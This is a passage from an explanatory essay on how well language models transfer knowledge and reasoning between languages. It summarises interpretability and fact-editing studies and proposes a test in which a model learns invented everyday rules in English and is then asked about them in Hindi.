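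The 90% is probably too high, because some answers can be guessed from the questions alone. In one sample question, about the recurring theme of a pop song, the correct option is love and longing. A model could choose that in every language without having read about the song. Testing the models on the same questions before the training would show how common this is.

The benchmark rules out prior exposure more convincingly than ECLeKTic, which relies on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. However, the benchmark covers only entertainment and sport.

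### Looking inside the model

Other researchers examine what happens inside a model when it reads the same content in different languages. A model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model compares *h* with a learned list of numbers *u*ₜ for each token *t* in its vocabulary:

P(next token is *t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*) / Σₛ exp(*u*ₛ · *h*)

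The *logit lens* applies this formula to *h* from an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used it on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. Some prompts describe an everyday thing, such as an object used to play soccer and basketball, and the model has to supply the Chinese word for it.

In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability. Then the English word's probability rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70 on a translation task.

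Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because English dominated the training. The logit lens results don't show that the model translates the question into English, because most of the content of *h* in these layers had little to do with choosing the next token, and the lens couldn't detect that content.

A shared set of concepts can also form without English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90%. They then trained a second network to reproduce part of each model's computation using *features*, units that are active only in certain contexts and are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

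For each feature, they worked out the share *p* of its active passages that came from each of the five languages and calculated

multilingual score = −Σ *p* log *p* / log 5

The score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language and 1 for a feature that responds equally to all five. A feature split evenly between two languages scores 0.43. In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers, whatever the training mixture. Scores also peaked in the middle layers of a model trained on equal parts of the four other languages and no English.

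Changing a model's features is a stronger test than observing them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and for opposites that the three languages shared, and separate features for the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot". The model was therefore using the shared features to reach its answers.

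Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Anthropic says this suggests Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. The experiments didn't test whether it can, and a model could also end up with shared features after learning the opposite of "small" separately from text in each language.

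The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those cases, the features captured only a small part of the computation.

### Changing a fact in one language

A model may share features for "small" across languages and still store a whole fact more than once. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. They took a fact that a model already got right, such as the city where Bach was born, and adjusted the model's parameters until it gave a particular wrong city in one language. They then asked for the birthplace in other languages. If the model gave the same wrong city, it probably used the same stored fact for those languages, but if it still gave the original answer, it probably had more than one copy.

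The researchers edited 500 known facts in each of 13 languages, using models with about seven billion parameters. BLOOM answered 36% of the facts from one language correctly in the other, averaged over pairs of languages with different scripts, but only 8.4% of the edits carried over. If each pair of matching answers had come from a single stored fact, and the editing had worked perfectly, about 36% of the edits should have carried over. Both figures were higher for Mistral on pairs with the same script, at 54.7% of facts and 37.6% of edits.

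So a model can give matching answers in two languages while sharing little stored knowledge between them. Separate storage is harder to show than shared storage, because an edit may fail to carry over for other reasons. For example, it might attach the wrong city to the English spelling of Bach's name without changing the underlying fact. The editing methods also mainly target the middle layers, as Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge, so they could miss sharing in other layers.

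Their results also suggest how much knowledge does not transfer between languages. On average, the models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. Some of the 42.5% must be luck, since each model had 13 languages in which to guess correctly.

*Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) reports more sharing. It found that the same fact in different languages generally activates a common set of neurons, and that changing those neurons updates the fact in several languages at once. Both findings can be right if a fact depends on some neurons that all languages use and others that only one language uses. The result of an edit would then depend on which neurons it changed.

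### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Some abilities cross between languages much more easily than stored facts. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with questions that contain everything needed to answer them. One logic question, with invented names, states that Alex is Aurora Vale and that everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta. The model has to conclude that Alex is Omicron Delta. Other questions involve arithmetic or rearranging a list of words.

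They tuned four models on such questions in English and tested them in nine other languages. Their transfer ratio is the share of questions answered correctly in English that the model also answers correctly in the other language, corrected for guessing. Suppose a model gets 80 yes-or-no questions right in English and 68 of those right in German. The share is 0.85, and the ratio is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

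For seven of the nine languages, the ratio on the self-contained questions was often above 90%. It was much lower for Llama-2 in Arabic and Hebrew, but versions of the model with additional training in Hebrew exceeded 95% in that language, so the original model's low ratio there was apparently due to poor Hebrew rather than poor reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also used two English datasets usually described as commonsense tests, StrategyQA and QASC, which come with the facts needed for each question. Transfer improved as they supplied more of those facts in the prompt. Part of that improvement may have come from the questions becoming easier, because the ratio rises with accuracy in the second language even without any transfer.

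The comparison of neurons doesn't have this problem. In Llama-2, the self-contained questions activated the same neurons across languages much more often than questions that required recalling a fact. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that models reason with shared neurons but store knowledge separately for each language. They didn't identify the neurons that hold particular facts, so separate storage is still a hypothesis.

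Common sense involves both knowledge and reasoning. To see why a trophy that is too big won't fit in a suitcase, a model mostly has to compare two sizes, which is close to reasoning. To see why someone packed an item in bubble wrap, it first has to know what bubble wrap is for, and the reasoning after that is trivial. Most questions in the commonsense tests seem closer to the bubble wrap example, so a model that transfers reasoning well across languages would still need the relevant knowledge to answer them.

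Everyday facts may still transfer better than facts about people. Everyday facts come up constantly in English text, and in the Persian experiment frequent subjects transferred best. They also don't require a model to recognise unfamiliar names in another script. Han and colleagues' results fit this expectation, because their models lost accuracy on named entities but not on common sense when they had less Chinese text. However, the smaller amount of Chinese text may have contained enough everyday facts for the models to learn them without transfer.

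### Keeping everyday knowledge out of a language

Repeating the Persian experiment with everyday facts would settle this, but it is hard to see how researchers could do it. To keep a model from learning that glass breaks, they would have to delete passages that only imply it, as well as sentences containing "glass" and "break". Such passages might include a story about someone sweeping up the pieces of a window, or a warning not to walk barefoot near a dropped bottle. No list of names or spellings would catch them all.

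Deleting every mention of glass would be more thorough, but the text would then lack the word as well as the fact, so the model couldn't interpret the question. It would also remove a lot of text. Deleting 437 named subjects removed 8.5% of the Persian tokens, and many everyday nouns are far more common than the names of scientists or cities.

Using recent events doesn't help either, because commonsense facts, such as how glass behaves, don't change after a model's training ends. The remaining option is to use invented knowledge, but nobody seems to have published a test in which a model learns an invented everyday rule in one language and has to apply it in another. The nearest is *Test, then Route* (2026), which uses rules such as answering "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, in six languages including Tamil and Sinhala. But the prompt contains the rule, in the same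 language as the rest of the question, so the model never has to remember it from another language.

### A test with invented rules

Such a test could work like this:

1. Write 500 rules from ordinary words, such as "blue rope shrinks when it gets wet" or "a guest who leaves a shoe on the doorstep is staying for dinner". Give each rule an opposite, for example that blue rope stretches.
2. Write English stories in which people act on the rules without stating them. Someone who expects rain might tie up a boat with plenty of slack in the blue rope. Real text usually conveys common sense in this indirect way.
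3. Tune two copies of a model on the stories. For every rule, one copy gets the rule and the other gets its opposite.
4. Ask both copies the same questions in Hindi. If a blue rope is stretched between two posts and it rains all night, is the rope tighter or looser in the morning?
5. Repeat the process with two new copies and Hindi versions of the stories, to find out how well the model can learn the rules directly.

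Using ordinary words avoids the difficulty with names, because the model has already learned "blue" and "rope" in Hindi, and no string in the English stories reveals the Hindi answer. The opposite rules control for guessing, because the right answer for one copy is wrong for the other. A model that always chooses "tighter" would average exactly 50% across the two copies.

If the Hindi stories led to 80% accuracy and the English ones to 62%, from a baseline of 50%, the gain from English would be 12 points, or 40% of the 30-point gain from Hindi. With one question per rule, the margin of error on the 62% would be about 3 points. Putting a Hindi story in the prompt would help show whether the model's errors came from failing to remember the rule or from difficulty with the Hindi or the reasoning.

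A high score would be more informative than a low one, because the invented rules may transfer less well than real everyday facts. Guo and colleagues warn that invented facts may transfer badly if they clash with what a model has already learned, and every model has learned that a rope's colour doesn't affect its length. The customs should clash less, so they need a separate score. The model would also learn these rules from a few stories at the end of training, whereas it learns real everyday facts throughout. Varying the number of stories per rule from ten to a thousand would show whether repetition in English improves the answers in Hindi.
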